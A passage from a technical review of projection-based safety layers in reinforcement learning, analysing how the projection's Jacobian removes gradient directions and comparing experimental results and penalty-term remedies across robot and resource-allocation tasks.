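where q_pol is the critic for the policy version. Differentiating both sides with respect to u gives

∇u q_env = ∇uΦ · ∇ū q_pol,

which is the gradient that projection in the policy sends to the proposal. An exact critic in the environment version thus has the projection's Jacobian built into its slope.

Any practical difference must therefore come from errors in the critic. Along the line u2 = 1 in the rectangle, the exact q_env has a slope of −1 just inside the limit and 0 just outside. A neural network tends to round off such a kink. Replacing each value with the average over all points within 0.5 on either side gives a simple approximation of this rounding. At u1 = 1.2, the smoothed function has a slope of −0.21, which pulls the proposal back towards the rectangle. From u1 = 1.5 outwards, the slope is 0, so rounding helps close to the boundary but not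 at u1 = 3.

Farther out, a learned critic will not be perfectly flat, but its slope may point the wrong way. If the best action is at (2, 1), the same smoothing pushes the proposal outward instead, with a slope of 0.69 at u1 = 1.2. This does not reduce the reward in this state, but it makes the policy rely more on the projection. Because the useful slope is an error in the critic, it should also shrink as the critic improves.

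Markgraf and colleagues give this as the reason that, in their experiments with deterministic policies, projection in the environment often trained better than plain projection in the policy. The explanation fits the theory, but their comparison is based on returns and how often the projection intervened, not on measurements of the critic's slope outside the safe action set.

### Fifty updates in a single state

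The navigation run that got stuck on a vertex is one of two small demonstrations in which Markgraf and colleagues isolate the effect in a single state. They train the critic by supervised learning on randomly chosen actions, then keep it fixed. The policy is a list of numbers, one for each component of the action, rather than a network. They adjust these numbers directly with fifty steps of gradient ascent, which rules out any help from other states.

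In the quadrotor task, the two numbers set the thrusts of a drone that moves in a vertical plane, and the best action is safe. Without projection, the fifty steps lead to the best action. With projection in the environment, the proposal never enters the safe action set and settles at a point whose projection is not the best safe action. With projection in the policy, the proposal makes no progress along the normal and also misses the best safe action.

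In the navigation task, the action's two numbers are the accelerations of the point mass. One obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best action is typically unsafe and the best safe action lies on the boundary. Without a projection, the policy settles on the unsafe action. With projection in the environment, it settles on a proposal outside the boundary, along the normal from the best safe action. The projection maps this proposal to the best safe action, so the stall does not hurt performance. With projection in the policy, the run ends on the vertex instead. Projection in the environment has a similar but weaker effect near the vertices.

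The two tasks match the cases above. The environment version loses reward when the best action is inside the safe set, but not when it is outside. The exception is at a vertex, where a run can stop short of the best safe action even if the unconstrained optimum is unsafe. The demonstrations each cover only one state and one starting point, so we cannot estimate from them how often training ends this way.

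The environment version does not always fix the problem. Training stalled with it too in the quadrotor run, where the critic had only one state to fit.

### Stochastic policies with the log-probability gradient

A stochastic policy can draw a sample, project it and execute the result. Training then uses the gradient of the sample's log-probability to adjust its probability according to the outcome, without differentiating the projection. But the executed action has no ordinary density whose logarithm can be differentiated, because the projection concentrates the probability of whole regions on single boundary points.

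Gros and colleagues prove that the density of the proposal can take its place:

∇θ J = E[ A(x, ū) · ∇θ log πθ(u | x) ], with ū = Φ(x, u).

In the formula, A is the advantage of the executed action ū, while the log-probability is that of the proposal u. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that keeps actions slightly inside the boundary. This approximation is locally invertible, so by the change-of-variables rule, the density of the executed action equals the density of the proposal times a determinant. The determinant does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient of the log-density. Letting the approximation approach the exact projection gives the formula.

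#### When both attachments give identical updates

For one common group of algorithms, the two attachments are not merely similar but identical. These algorithms learn only a state value v(x) and compute the score from it by generalized advantage estimation. The estimate starts from the surprise at each step,

δₜ = rₜ + γ v(xₜ₊₁) − v(xₜ),

which is positive if the step went better than the state value predicted. The score of an action adds up this surprise and the later ones with decreasing weights:

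Ψₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …, with λ between 0 and 1.

Markgraf and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that, from the same initial parameters, every update of the policy and of the value function is the same for both attachments. In both, the rewards and states in the formula come from executed actions, and the log-probability is that of the proposal. The value function takes no action as input, so it is the same whether the algorithm counts the proposal or the executed action as "the action". The first update is therefore identical, and so is each one after it. A2C, an actor-critic algorithm of this type, gave the same results for both attachments in their experiments.

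The proof does not apply to a critic that takes the action as an input. One way of attaching the projection would train that critic on proposed actions and the other on executed actions, and the two learned critics would generally differ. Markgraf and colleagues also leave out PPO and SAC, two popular algorithms whose additional modifications would need their own derivations.

#### How much signal the samples carry

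Identical updates can still be poor. The log-probability gradient does not involve the projection's Jacobian, but samples that project to the same action still receive the same score. The gradient can point back into the safe set only if some samples land there.

In the rectangle, u2 is fixed at 1 and u1 is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average gradient with respect to the curve's mean is as follows.

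| Mean of u1 | Samples inside the limits | Average gradient for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16% | −0.075 |
| 2 | 2.3% | −0.014 |
| 3 | 0.003% | −0.00002 |

All three gradients point inward, but at a mean of 3 only about one sample in 30,000 is safe before the projection. A typical batch contains none, so all its samples earn the same return and there is no basis for favouring any of them. The gradient is therefore useless in practice, even though it is no longer exactly zero.

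More noise lets samples land inside the limit when the mean is farther outside, but it also changes the objective. With a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.5, the average gradient is +0.064, which points outward. Many samples now fall far to the left of the best action, where the value is lower than at the right-hand limit. A policy this noisy gets a higher average value by staying outside and letting the projection set u1 to 1, so the gradient is correct for that policy even though the best single action is inside.

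#### Projecting before sampling

The order of sampling and projection also matters. The result of Gros and colleagues applies when the policy samples an action and then projects it. If a projection instead computes the centre of the bell curve that the policy samples from, the log-probability depends on the policy's parameters through that projection, so the update again includes its Jacobian. *SAGE* combines both approaches, starting with a decision tree that uses a series of threshold tests to select a simple control formula for each robot's command. It passes these commands through a safety map, samples around the result, and then projects the sample exactly before execution. The likelihood uses the sample before projection, while rewards and critic targets use the executed action. Only the map before sampling needs a derivative, so *SAGE* softens that map and leaves the final projection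 exact.

### Differentiable simulators

Some methods need no critic to estimate how an action affects the reward, because they train in a simulator built from differentiable operations. The program follows the chain rule from each reward back through the simulated physics to the action. Walter and colleagues insert the projection between policy and simulator, which gives for each step t

∂rₜ/∂uₜ = ( ∂rₜ/∂ūₜ + ∂rₜ/∂xₜ₊₁ · ∂xₜ₊₁/∂ūₜ ) · ∂ūₜ/∂uₜ.

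The bracket contains the executed action's direct effect on the reward and its indirect effect through the next state. The last factor is the projection's Jacobian. Rewards from later steps add terms to the bracket, but the Jacobian still multiplies the whole bracket. The gradient that reaches the proposal therefore loses its normal component, as with projection in the policy, however accurate the derivatives are. A learned critic's errors might restore a slope, but an exact simulator has no such errors.

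Noise also helps if the policy is stochastic and the simulator differentiates through each sample, because samples inside the safe action set pass on the full gradient and only those outside lose the normal component. In the rectangle example, the average over all samples is the same as in the table above. The two methods differ in how much individual batches scatter around that average.

#### Limits that depend on earlier decisions

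A simulated trajectory applies the projection many times, which raises the question of whether the losses build up. Let F stand for the simulator's rule for the next state. The effect of one state on the next is

dxₜ₊₁/dxₜ = ∂F/∂x + ∂F/∂ū · ( ∂Φ/∂x + ∂Φ/∂u · ∂π/∂x ).

Even if the Jacobian ∂Φ/∂u is zero at some step, gradients can still flow through the state. The derivative ∂F/∂x captures the physics, such as a moving robot continuing to move whatever the policy does, and ∂Φ/∂x captures the effect of the state on the safe action set. A zero ∂Φ/∂u in the middle of a trajectory therefore prevents learning about the proposal at that step, but it does not necessarily stop gradients from later rewards from reaching earlier proposals.

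*Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (Helm, Doerr and colleagues, 2026) uses the second path, so the signal is "routed rather than lost". Its policy plans production in a supply network, and a projection in every period keeps the plan within the available material and machine capacity. If a limit depends on the state, the executed action has a derivative with respect to the limit as well as the proposal. When a plant runs out of a part, raising its production target has no effect, but ordering more of the part earlier would have raised output, and the gradient reaches that earlier order.

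This path does not exist for a fixed limit, such as a machine's capacity. Helm and colleagues consider the loss of signal natural, since no decision can relax a fixed capacity. That argument works if the best output is above the capacity. But if the best output is below it, a target stuck above the capacity needs to be lowered, and there is no gradient to lower it.

When a limit depends on the state, the gradient can pass through the limit, but it still does not correct the proposed action. Suppose a plant has 6 units of material and a target of 10, but the best output is 4. The derivative of output is 0 with respect to the target and 1 with respect to the material. Training can therefore lower output by ordering less material, until the shortage limits output to 4 while the target stays at 10. This lowers the cost, but the policy depends on the constraint as much as before.

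In supply planning, the more common problem is that planners want more than the resources allow, so the best action often lies outside the feasible set and the lost signal does less harm. On small instances with three items, where the optimum is known, the policy of Helm and colleagues came within 1.0% of the optimum on average. Training diverged when the researchers left out the projection's derivatives, so the method needed them even though they were missing some directions.

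## Measurements of the lost gradient and its cost

The first evidence of the problem was poor training results, before anyone had compared gradients. Pham and colleagues tested their projection layer on reaching tasks with simulated and real robots, and penalised unsafe proposals from the start. *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar, presented three methods based on DDPG for allocating limited resources, and tested them on simulated emergency services and bike sharing. Markgraf and colleagues credit both papers with linking the effect to worse performance. Training can go badly for many reasons, so showing that the projection's derivative is responsible requires comparing the gradient on both sides of the projection.

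### The gradient before and after the projection

Lin and colleagues measured the lost gradient in a bike-sharing simulator that Bhatia and colleagues had also used. The policy distributes 150 bikes over five stations with room for 35 each. The reward penalizes moving bikes, customers who find none, and stations that overflow. The policy was a DDPG network with a differentiable projection as its last layer. During training, they recorded the length of the critic's gradient at the executed action and the length of what remained after it had passed back through the projection. The gradient at the action was never zero, but what remained after the projection was close to zero most of the time, and the policy learned almost nothing.

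Measuring the gradient on both sides of the projection gives the most direct evidence for the zero-gradient effect, because nothing else lies between the two points. A badly tuned step size or an unlucky random seed can harm training, but neither makes the gradient vanish between those points.

The shape of the safe action set helps explain why so little of the gradient survived. Lin and colleagues list the constraints for a smaller version with three stations. With five stations, the same rules require the entries to add up to 150 and each to lie between 0 and 35. Full stations would hold 175 bikes, so 25 places are always empty. At each corner of this set, four stations are full and the fifth holds 10 bikes. Any proposal that gives one station more than 25 fewer bikes than each of the others projects to a corner. For example, (40, 40, 40, 40, 5) becomes (35, 35, 35, 35, 10), and no gradient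 gets through.

Three things make the measurement harder to interpret. First, the total of 150 is an equality constraint, so it is active at every executed action and always removes one direction from the gradient. This loss is harmless because no allowed action lies in that direction. Second, the critic was trained only on allocations that add up to 150, so its slope towards "more bikes everywhere" is arbitrary, and its gradient could be nonzero even at the best allocation. Third, we can't tell from the length of a gradient whether the lost part pointed into the safe action set or out of it. The comparison therefore establishes that the projection removed most of the gradient, but not how much harm this did.

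The returns in the same experiment do not establish how much the lost gradient affects performance either. Averaged over five seeds, the final return was −16,686 with the differentiable projection and −16,123 for a baseline that projected the actions but left the projection out of the policy update. Differentiating through the projection was so slow that Lin and colleagues updated that policy only once every 50 steps, with batches of 16 states instead of 64. Of the 100,000 training steps, the first 10,000 only collected data, which left about 1,800 updates for that policy and up to 90,000 for the baseline. Its lower return may simply reflect too little training.

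On their other tasks, the differentiable projection beat this baseline twice and lost once:

| Task | Differentiable projection | Projection left out of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Network with nine data rates | 1,668 | 1,514 |
| Two-joint robot | −7.25 | −11.15 |
| Running robot with six joints | 1,399 | 2,747 |

The baseline is weak because it trains the critic on executed actions but uses the critic's slope at the proposed action, where the critic has no data. It therefore implements neither projection in the policy nor projection in the environment.

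The network task shows that a policy can evidently also start inside the safe action set and lose its gradient after training pushes it out. At first, the policy with the differentiable projection proposed small data rates, which mostly respected the links' capacity, and its returns were moderate. As training raised the rates, more proposals exceeded that capacity, and the policy ended with a low return. Lin and colleagues had expected the worst losses at the beginning of training.

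### Stalled and slower runs

Counting failed runs is another way to look for the effect. Walter and colleagues did this with short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which differentiates through a simulator for a limited number of steps and uses a critic to estimate the value of what follows. They trained ten seeds per task, with and without a projection.

| Task | Projection | Stuck runs | Steps until convergence | Return |
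|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1 of 10 | 12,800 | −8 |
| Pendulum | yes | 2 of 10 | 23,360 | −8 |
| Quadrotor | no | 0 of 10 | 20,364 | −157 |
| Quadrotor | yes | 0 of 10 | 45,683 | −333 |
| Energy system | no | 1 of 10 | 259,600 | −114,164 |
| Energy system | yes | 0 of 10 | 366,960 | −89,167 |

The extra stuck run on the pendulum is weak evidence for a total loss of gradient. Three stuck runs cannot split evenly between two groups, so the group with the projection would have more of them half the time even if the projection made no difference.

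Training speed on the pendulum is more informative. The runs that converged reached the same return with and without the projection, but took almost twice as long with it. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap: 10,808 to 15,360 steps without the projection and 18,560 to 28,800 with it. Stalled proposals would cause such a delay if only updates from other states could move them back inside the constraint boundary.

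On the quadrotor, no run counted as stuck, but the return was far lower with the projection. The confidence intervals are also well apart, at −169 to −140 without the projection and −394 to −265 with it. Walter and colleagues describe several of these runs as very slow or completely stalled. They did not count them as stuck because they define a run as converged when it comes within 5% of the return of its final policy, and that policy may be poor. The average returns exclude stuck runs, so the −8 on the pendulum describes only the runs that succeeded.

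The quadrotor result is this study's clearest sign that losing gradient directions lowers the return. The best action in that task is mostly safe, so the constraints themselves should reduce the reward only a little. But the missing directions may not explain the whole gap, because the return was −251 with a map that keeps every direction but shrinks some of them. Walter and colleagues also tuned the algorithm's settings for training without a safeguard and reused them for training with one, which puts every safeguard at a disadvantage.

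On the energy system, the building-control task, the projection seemed to help SHAC, but the intervals overlap (−146,048 to −79,760 without the projection and −111,791 to −62,775 with it). SHAC did badly either way, while PPO, which estimates its gradient from sampled actions, reached −2,739 without a safeguard. Walter and colleagues suspect that noise in this task makes the simulator's derivatives less accurate. If so, a weaker gradient may have made training more stable.

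A projection also changes which states the system visits, and this can improve learning. Adding a projection raised the return of PPO, which does not differentiate through it, from −596 to −10 on the pendulum and from −1,710 to −402 on the quadrotor. In these balancing tasks, the projection steers exploration towards useful states. SHAC presumably gets some of the same benefit. If so, the lost gradient did more damage on the quadrotor than SHAC's lower return suggests, because better exploration offset part of it.

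Some failures under a projection do not come from its Jacobian. With the projection in the environment, soft actor-critic's return on the pendulum fell from −14 to −1,083. It had come close to the best return at the first evaluation, before its critic diverged.

### The same projection in two places

A projected policy differs from an unprotected one in both its allowed actions and its gradient, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the gradient. Markgraf and colleagues instead used the same projection throughout and changed only where it was attached. They used TD3, a refinement of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. They trained seven runs per setting and tested each on ten seeds. The table gives means and standard deviations. An intervention is a time step at which the projection changed the proposed action.

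| Task | Projection in | Return | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | policy | −10.5 ± 7.4 | 4.1 ± 5.1 |
| Pendulum | environment | −11.5 ± 7.2 | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| Quadrotor | policy | −66.3 ± 16.8 | 199.7 ± 0.6 |
| Quadrotor | environment | −49.4 ± 6.8 | 194.2 ± 14.0 |
| Navigation | policy | −51.3 ± 23.0 | 81.7 ± 35.2 |
| Navigation | environment | −34.2 ± 20.1 | 83.9 ± 34.0 |
| Energy system | policy | −26.5 ± 19.3 | 23.0 ± 0.1 |
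| Energy system | environment | −16.1 ± 8.8 | 17.2 ± 7.4 |

Projection in the environment did better on three of the four tasks. The standard deviations seem to combine variation between training runs with variation between test episodes. If all the variation came from the seven training runs, the gap would be about 2.5 standard errors for the quadrotor, 1.5 for navigation and 1.3 for the energy system. If it all came from the test episodes, each figure would be about three times as large. The quadrotor result is convincing in both cases, but the other two are less certain.

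Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor averages to several runs that did not converge. The spread of results on the quadrotor and the energy system is consistent with this explanation, as it is more than twice as large for projection in the policy. An average over good and failed runs describes neither group well. The risk of a failed run would be more useful to someone who plans to train a single controller, but seven runs are too few to estimate it.

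The two attachments did about equally well on the pendulum, although its single action component should in theory make it the worst case. The trained policies there needed only about four corrections per episode with the projection in the policy and almost none with it in the environment. On the quadrotor, the average was 199.7 corrections with a spread of 0.6, which suggests that the projection corrected nearly every step of a 200-step episode. The energy system shows the same pattern at 23 corrections. So how often proposals leave the safe action set appears to matter more than how many directions the Jacobian removes when they do.

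The number of corrections is still a poor proxy for return. In the navigation task, the two ways of attaching the projection needed almost the same number of corrections, but their returns differed by 17. On the quadrotor, projection in the environment gave a much higher return, although it corrected 194 steps per episode. The proposed actions also stayed outside the constraint boundary, but they projected to better actions.

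The tasks ranked differently with A2C, the stochastic algorithm for which both attachments give identical updates. Its navigation return of −19.5 was better than either TD3 result, but its pendulum return was only −177, with 170 interventions per episode. The likely reason is action aliasing among the samples. A distance penalty raised the return to about −7.5, which supports this explanation.

The experiments by Markgraf et al. and Walter et al. are not fully independent, because the two teams share members and both studies use a pendulum, a quadrotor and an energy system. None of the tasks has more than two action components, so the experiments do not test how the loss grows when an action has many components and breaks several limits at once.

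### A benchmark with up to six joints

The largest comparison is more favourable to projection in the policy. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 algorithms on four simulated robots: Reacher (an arm with two joints), Hopper (three joints), HalfCheetah (six) and Walker2d (six). The constraints limit torque or mechanical power, which is torque times joint speed. Each combination of algorithm and task was run with ten seeds, for 300,000 training steps on Reacher and a million on the other robots.

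The table shows the TD3 results without penalties where the differentiable projection was available. It gives average rewards, where higher is better, and their standard errors. "Positive power" counts only the joints a motor is driving, not those it is braking. The last column is the weak baseline from Lin and colleagues' experiments.

| Robot and limit | Projection in the policy | Projection in the environment | Projection left out of the update |
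|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, torque in a disc | 19.12 ± 0.30 | 17.81 ± 0.33 | −4.65 ± 0.59 |
| Reacher, power 0.3 | 17.72 ± 0.42 | 18.17 ± 0.30 | 17.32 ± 0.37 |
| Reacher, power 1 | 18.01 ± 0.18 | 17.32 ± 0.31 | 17.44 ± 0.53 |
| Reacher, power 3 | 16.48 ± 0.60 | 17.32 ± 0.36 | 17.59 ± 0.32 |
| Reacher, positive power 1 | 17.54 ± 0.34 | 17.58 ± 0.28 | 17.90 ± 0.29 |
| HalfCheetah, power 20 | 7,053 ± 239 | 5,826 ± 366 | 4,108 ± 399 |
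| Hopper, positive power 10 | 3,154 ± 122 | 3,193 ± 61 | 3,166 ± 70 |
| Walker2d, positive power 10 | 2,837 ± 431 | 3,409 ± 267 | 2,138 ± 251 |

Projection in the policy has the higher average in three of the eight rows, and projection in the environment has it in the other five. Most of the gaps are small compared with their standard errors. The two clearest gaps, for the torque disc and HalfCheetah, both favour projection in the policy. These results would be hard to explain if the zero-gradient effect always made training worse.

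Several features of the benchmark may have reduced the effect. Kasaura and colleagues squash each network output into the range from −1 to 1 before the projection, which limits how far a proposal can drift. For the torque disc, whose radius is about 0.22, the farthest possible proposal has length 1.41 and still receives about 16% of the tangential gradient. They also report the reward of each run's best policy, tested again over 50 episodes, so a run that learns well and then stalls or collapses keeps its earlier score. Finally, the constraints restrict only the present action, whereas most of the safe action sets in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments must also guarantee safety at later times.

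The benchmark uses the same HalfCheetah limit as Lin and colleagues, but the order of the methods is reversed. In their experiment, the differentiable projection's return was about half that of the weak baseline (1,399 against 2,747). In the benchmark, where both methods used TD3 and batches of 16, its return was 72% higher than the baseline's. The change of algorithm and the infrequent policy updates in the earlier study may each explain part of the reversal. The reversal is a good reason not to treat the earlier returns as a measure of the harm done by a vanishing gradient.

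The last column also shows that leaving out the Jacobian does not by itself fix the problem. With the torque disc, the update that ignored the projection ended at −4.65, while the update with the Jacobian reached 19.12. A gradient with a missing direction can be much more useful than a full gradient from a critic that was never trained on the actions it evaluates.

Kasaura and colleagues have no results for projection in the policy under the most complicated constraints, such as a power limit combined with a limit that depends on the joint angles, because the software they used could not differentiate those projections. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the cases where several constraints are likely to be active together.

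### Computing time

Training takes much longer with the projection in the policy than with it in the environment, even when the agents learn equally well. Markgraf and colleagues timed 10,000 training steps of TD3 on the same processor. With the projection in the policy, training took 3.6 times as long for navigation, 6.0 times for the pendulum, 12.0 times for the quadrotor and 12.3 times for the energy system.

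The difference comes from how often the program solves the projection problem. With projection in the environment, it does so once per action. With projection in the policy, each policy update needs a projection and its derivative for every state in the batch. The critic needs further projections because its target contains the value of the next executed action.

The amount of computation also depends on the safe action set. In the navigation task, the solver only has to keep a single point, the action, inside a given set. In the other three tasks, it has to keep the whole set of possible next states inside a safe region, which takes many more variables.

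Walter and colleagues compared training times with and without the safeguard. On the pendulum, the projection made training 5.1 times slower for SHAC, 4.8 times for soft actor-critic and 4.5 times for PPO. Of these three, only SHAC differentiates through the projection, so most of its extra time probably went into solving the projection rather than differentiating through it. SHAC learns from trajectories it has just simulated, where the projections are already solved, whereas TD3 draws old states from a replay buffer and has to solve new projections for the current policy's proposed actions.

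Both studies used general-purpose software, and Markgraf and colleagues expect faster differentiable solvers to narrow the gap. If the safety problem splits into independent parts, a program can also solve the parts in parallel.

The derivative is currently slow to compute, which can reduce reward as well as lengthen training. Kasaura and colleagues found projection in the policy too slow to run with the tuned batch sizes for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so those rows of the table use batches of 16. On HalfCheetah, using the tuned batch size of 100 raised the reward for projection in the environment from 5,826 to 8,255, above the 7,053 that projection in the policy achieved with batches of 16.

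## Penalty terms that pull proposals back to the safe set

When one constraint is active, the projection removes a single direction from the gradient: the line through the proposal and the executed action. That direction is easy to recover, because the program already knows both points. The most common remedy adds a term to the policy's loss that grows with the distance between them:

p(u) = w‖u − Φ(u)‖², with a weight w > 0.

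This is the distance penalty. Training then maximises q(Φ(u)) − p(u) instead of q(Φ(u)) alone.

### The gradient of the distance penalty

By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty is

∇p(u) = 2w (I − ∇Φ(u)) (u − Φ(u)).

The correction u − Φ(u) is a combination of the active constraints' normals. The Jacobian ∇Φ turns every such combination into zero, so the second term drops out and

∇p(u) = 2w (u − Φ(u)).

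The property that causes the zero-gradient effect therefore leaves the penalty's gradient intact. Treating Φ(u) as a fixed target gives the same gradient, so a program can compute it without the projection's derivative. The gradient is zero for safe proposals and shrinks smoothly to zero as an unsafe proposal approaches the boundary.

On a flat face of the safe set, the critic's part of the update moves the proposal along the boundary and the penalty's part moves it towards the boundary. The two parts are perpendicular, so within a single state neither offsets the other. If several constraints are active, however, the projection removes several directions from the critic's gradient and the penalty restores only one of them.

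### Approaching the boundary without crossing it

In the rectangle example, the proposal (3, 0) exceeds the limit on u1 by 2, and the penalty's gradient is (4w, 0). A step of size η against this gradient turns an excess e into

e − 2wηe = (1 − 2wη) e.

With η = 1/4, as before, and w = 1, each update halves the excess. The penalty does not change the executed actions or their values.

| Update | Proposal without penalty | Proposal with penalty | Executed action | Value |
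|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | −1.25 |
| 1 | (3, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | −0.50 |
| 2 | (3, 0.75) | (1.5, 0.75) | (1, 0.75) | −0.31 |
| 3 | (3, 0.875) | (1.25, 0.875) | (1, 0.875) | −0.27 |
| limit | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.25 |

As long as 2wη is below 1, the excess shrinks but never reaches zero. After ten updates it is about 0.002, and the best action (0.5, 1) is still half a unit away. The result is worse at a corner. The penalty moves the proposal (3, 3) in a straight line towards the corner (1, 2), but every point along the way projects to that corner, so the value stays at −1.25.

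The penalty still makes the policy less dependent on the projection. Relaxing the limit on u1 from 1 to 2 reduced the value of the policy that stalled at (3, 1) by two units, but it barely reduces the value of a policy that proposes (1.002, 1).

It also reduces the push that the proposal needs to get inside, where the critic's full gradient takes over. Without the penalty, something has to move the proposal by 2 units. With it, a few thousandths are enough, and ordinary training offers several sources of such a push:

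- **Larger steps.** With w = 3 and η = 1/4, the first update moves the proposal from (3, 0) to (0, 0.5), which is inside the rectangle. The critic's gradient there is (1, 1) and leads to the best action. If w is above 4, the same update overshoots the far side.
- **The optimiser.** Momentum keeps a proposal moving after the penalty has faded. Some optimisers also divide each gradient by its recent average size, so their steps do not shrink in proportion to the excess.
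- **Noise.** Each update uses a random batch of states, so the proposals jitter.
- **Shared parameters.** An update computed in another state can move the proposal in this one.

If the best action lies outside the safe action set, the critic's gradient pushes a proposal inside the set back out to the boundary, where it should be.

### Distance, violation and a two-step update

Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) proposed the distance penalty in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* after drawing the gradient that reaches the proposal in two cases. When the best action lay outside the safe action set, the gradients outside the set pointed along the boundary towards the best safe action, so they needed no correction. When the best action lay inside the set, these gradients still pointed along the boundary and never inward. Designers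 often cannot know in advance which case applies, so the researchers recommend including the penalty unless the constraints are certain to be active.

Their heating experiment is close to that exception. The policy plans the water temperature in a radiant heating system for the next three hours, subject to comfort limits. Switching everything off would use the least energy but break the limits, so the best safe plan usually lies on the boundary. Chen and colleagues used a penalty weight of 10 but did not compare it with a weight of zero, so the experiment does not measure what the penalty contributed.

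A violation loss measures how far the proposal breaks the constraints instead of how far the projection moves it. If the constraints are Gu ≤ h and each row of G has length 1, the violation is

c(u) = ‖max(Gu − h, 0)‖.

Computing the violation loss does not require a projection. For a single flat constraint, c equals the distance to the safe action set, but with several constraints the two can differ. Under the limits u2 ≤ 0 and u1 + u2 ≤ 0, for example, the proposal (−1, 3) violates both, but its projection (−1, 0) lies on the boundary of only the first. The violation loss then also pushes the proposal parallel to that boundary, which changes the executed action. Because this loss is not squared, its slope does not shrink near the boundary, so the last step usually moves the proposal slightly inside the safe set.

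*Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds a penalty of this kind to the policy's loss, alongside a fast approximate projection layer. The paper argues that this works faster than adding the penalty to the reward, because it affects the policy from the first update instead of only after the critic has learned the penalty.

Pham and colleagues instead update the policy twice on each batch, first pairing the proposals with the reward minus the violation c, then pairing the executed actions with the plain reward. Their algorithm uses log-probabilities, so they address action aliasing among the samples rather than the projection's Jacobian.

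The first update gives aliased samples different scores. In the rectangle, when u1 was sampled from a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, the average gradient from the reward alone was −0.00002. Subtracting the violation from the reward adds almost exactly −1 to that average.

The second update is less dependable. For an executed action ū1 = 1, the log-probability gradient with respect to the mean is (1 − 3)/0.5² = −8, and the update multiplies this by the action's score. The mean therefore moves strongly inward if the score is good, but just as strongly outward if it is bad.

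The experiments fit this account. Pham and colleagues trained a simulated six-joint industrial arm to reach targets under 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints.

| Update uses | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals with penalty, then executed actions | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |
| Proposals only, no penalty | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Executed actions only | never | – |
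| No projection at all | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |

Pham and colleagues suspect that the executed actions were at first too far from the proposals to represent the policy. The two-step method adds a penalty and performs twice as many updates per batch, so its gain could come from either change. No run tested the penalty alone.

Work on differentiable action shields, which are safety filters that gradients can pass through, still uses a distance penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and a filter based on a learned prediction of falls. Their "anticipation loss" is the squared distance between the mean of the policy's Gaussian and the filtered action, with a weight of 0.01. It is the only part of the policy update that differentiates through the filter,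 since PPO's own loss does not.

The filter enforces one linear constraint, aᵀu ≥ c, and relaxes it when its predictions are uncertain. If a, c and the uncertainty σ stay fixed, the filter passes on the following share of the gradient along a:

(σ²/λ) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ), with λ = 1,000.

If a has length 1 and σ is 0.1, that share is about 0.00001, so the relaxation restores almost none of the gradient in the missing direction, and the policy still needs the extra loss. Ju and colleagues report fewer falls with their method than with two baselines, but none of their comparisons removes only the anticipation loss.

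### Why the place of the penalty matters

Many methods with the projection in the environment subtract the penalty from the reward. The critic then learns

q(x, u) = q_env(x, u) − q_pen(x, u),

where q_pen is the expected sum of present and future penalties. Along the line u2 = 1 to the right of the rectangle, q_env is flat, but q_pen rises with the excess. At u1 = 3, today's penalty alone gives the critic a slope of −4w, which points back towards the rectangle.

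Even with the penalty, a learned critic can keep the proposal outside the safe set. If the best action is (2, 1), the outward slope of a smoothed critic opposes the penalty. With the same averaging as before, and counting only the current step's penalty, the two slopes balance at u1 = 1.46 for w = 0.1 and at u1 = 1.25 for w = 1. The projection then corrects the proposal at every step, but by less than it would without the penalty.

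When the projection is part of the policy, a reward penalty does not restore the missing gradient direction. The critic takes only the executed action as input. The proposals (3, 1) and (1.1, 1) both lead to (1, 1) but incur different penalties, so the critic can at best learn an average. Any gradient it learns must then pass through the projection's Jacobian. If the penalty changes the critic's gradient at (1, 0) from (−1, 2) to (−5, 2), for example, the policy still receives (0, 2). Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the penalty has to enter the policy's loss directly.

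### A second critic for future penalties

The distance penalty covers only the current step. A proposal can be safe now but lead to a state in which the policy's next proposals need large corrections. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second network, the penalty critic, to estimate discounted future penalties:

q_pen(x, u) = E[hₜ + γhₜ₊₁ + γ²hₜ₊₂ + …], with h = w‖u − Φ(x, u)‖².

It takes the proposal as input, and the policy update becomes

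∇θJ = E[ ∇θπ · ∇uΦ · ∇ū q ] − E[ ∇θπ · ∇u q_pen ].

The second product contains no Jacobian of the projection, so its normal component survives.

The penalty critic can also have a slope inside the safe action set, where the distance penalty has none. Suppose that executing a larger u1 in the rectangle leads to a larger excess at the next step, equal to (1 + ū1)/2. With w = 1 and γ = 0.9, the future penalty is 0.9 · ((1 + ū1)/2)², which has a slope of 0.9 just inside the limit. This slope pushes a proposal just inside the limit further into the set.

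An exact penalty critic would still not move a proposal across the boundary in small steps. Outside the safe set, the next state depends only on the executed action, so the future part of q_pen is flat along the normal and only the current distance contributes a slope. But a learned critic smooths the kink at the boundary, so the slope from inside the set extends a little way outside. This probably explains the single-state demonstration by Markgraf and colleagues, in which fifty steps with the distance penalty brought the proposal to the boundary, while the penalty critic took it inside.

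Neither term adds much training time. On the quadrotor, projection in the policy multiplied training time by twelve on its own, by 10.5 with the distance penalty, and by 9.0 with the penalty critic.

### Returns on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the three kinds of penalty on their four tasks with TD3, using weights from 0.1 to 2. They paired the reward penalty with projection in the environment and the other two penalties with projection in the policy. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations.

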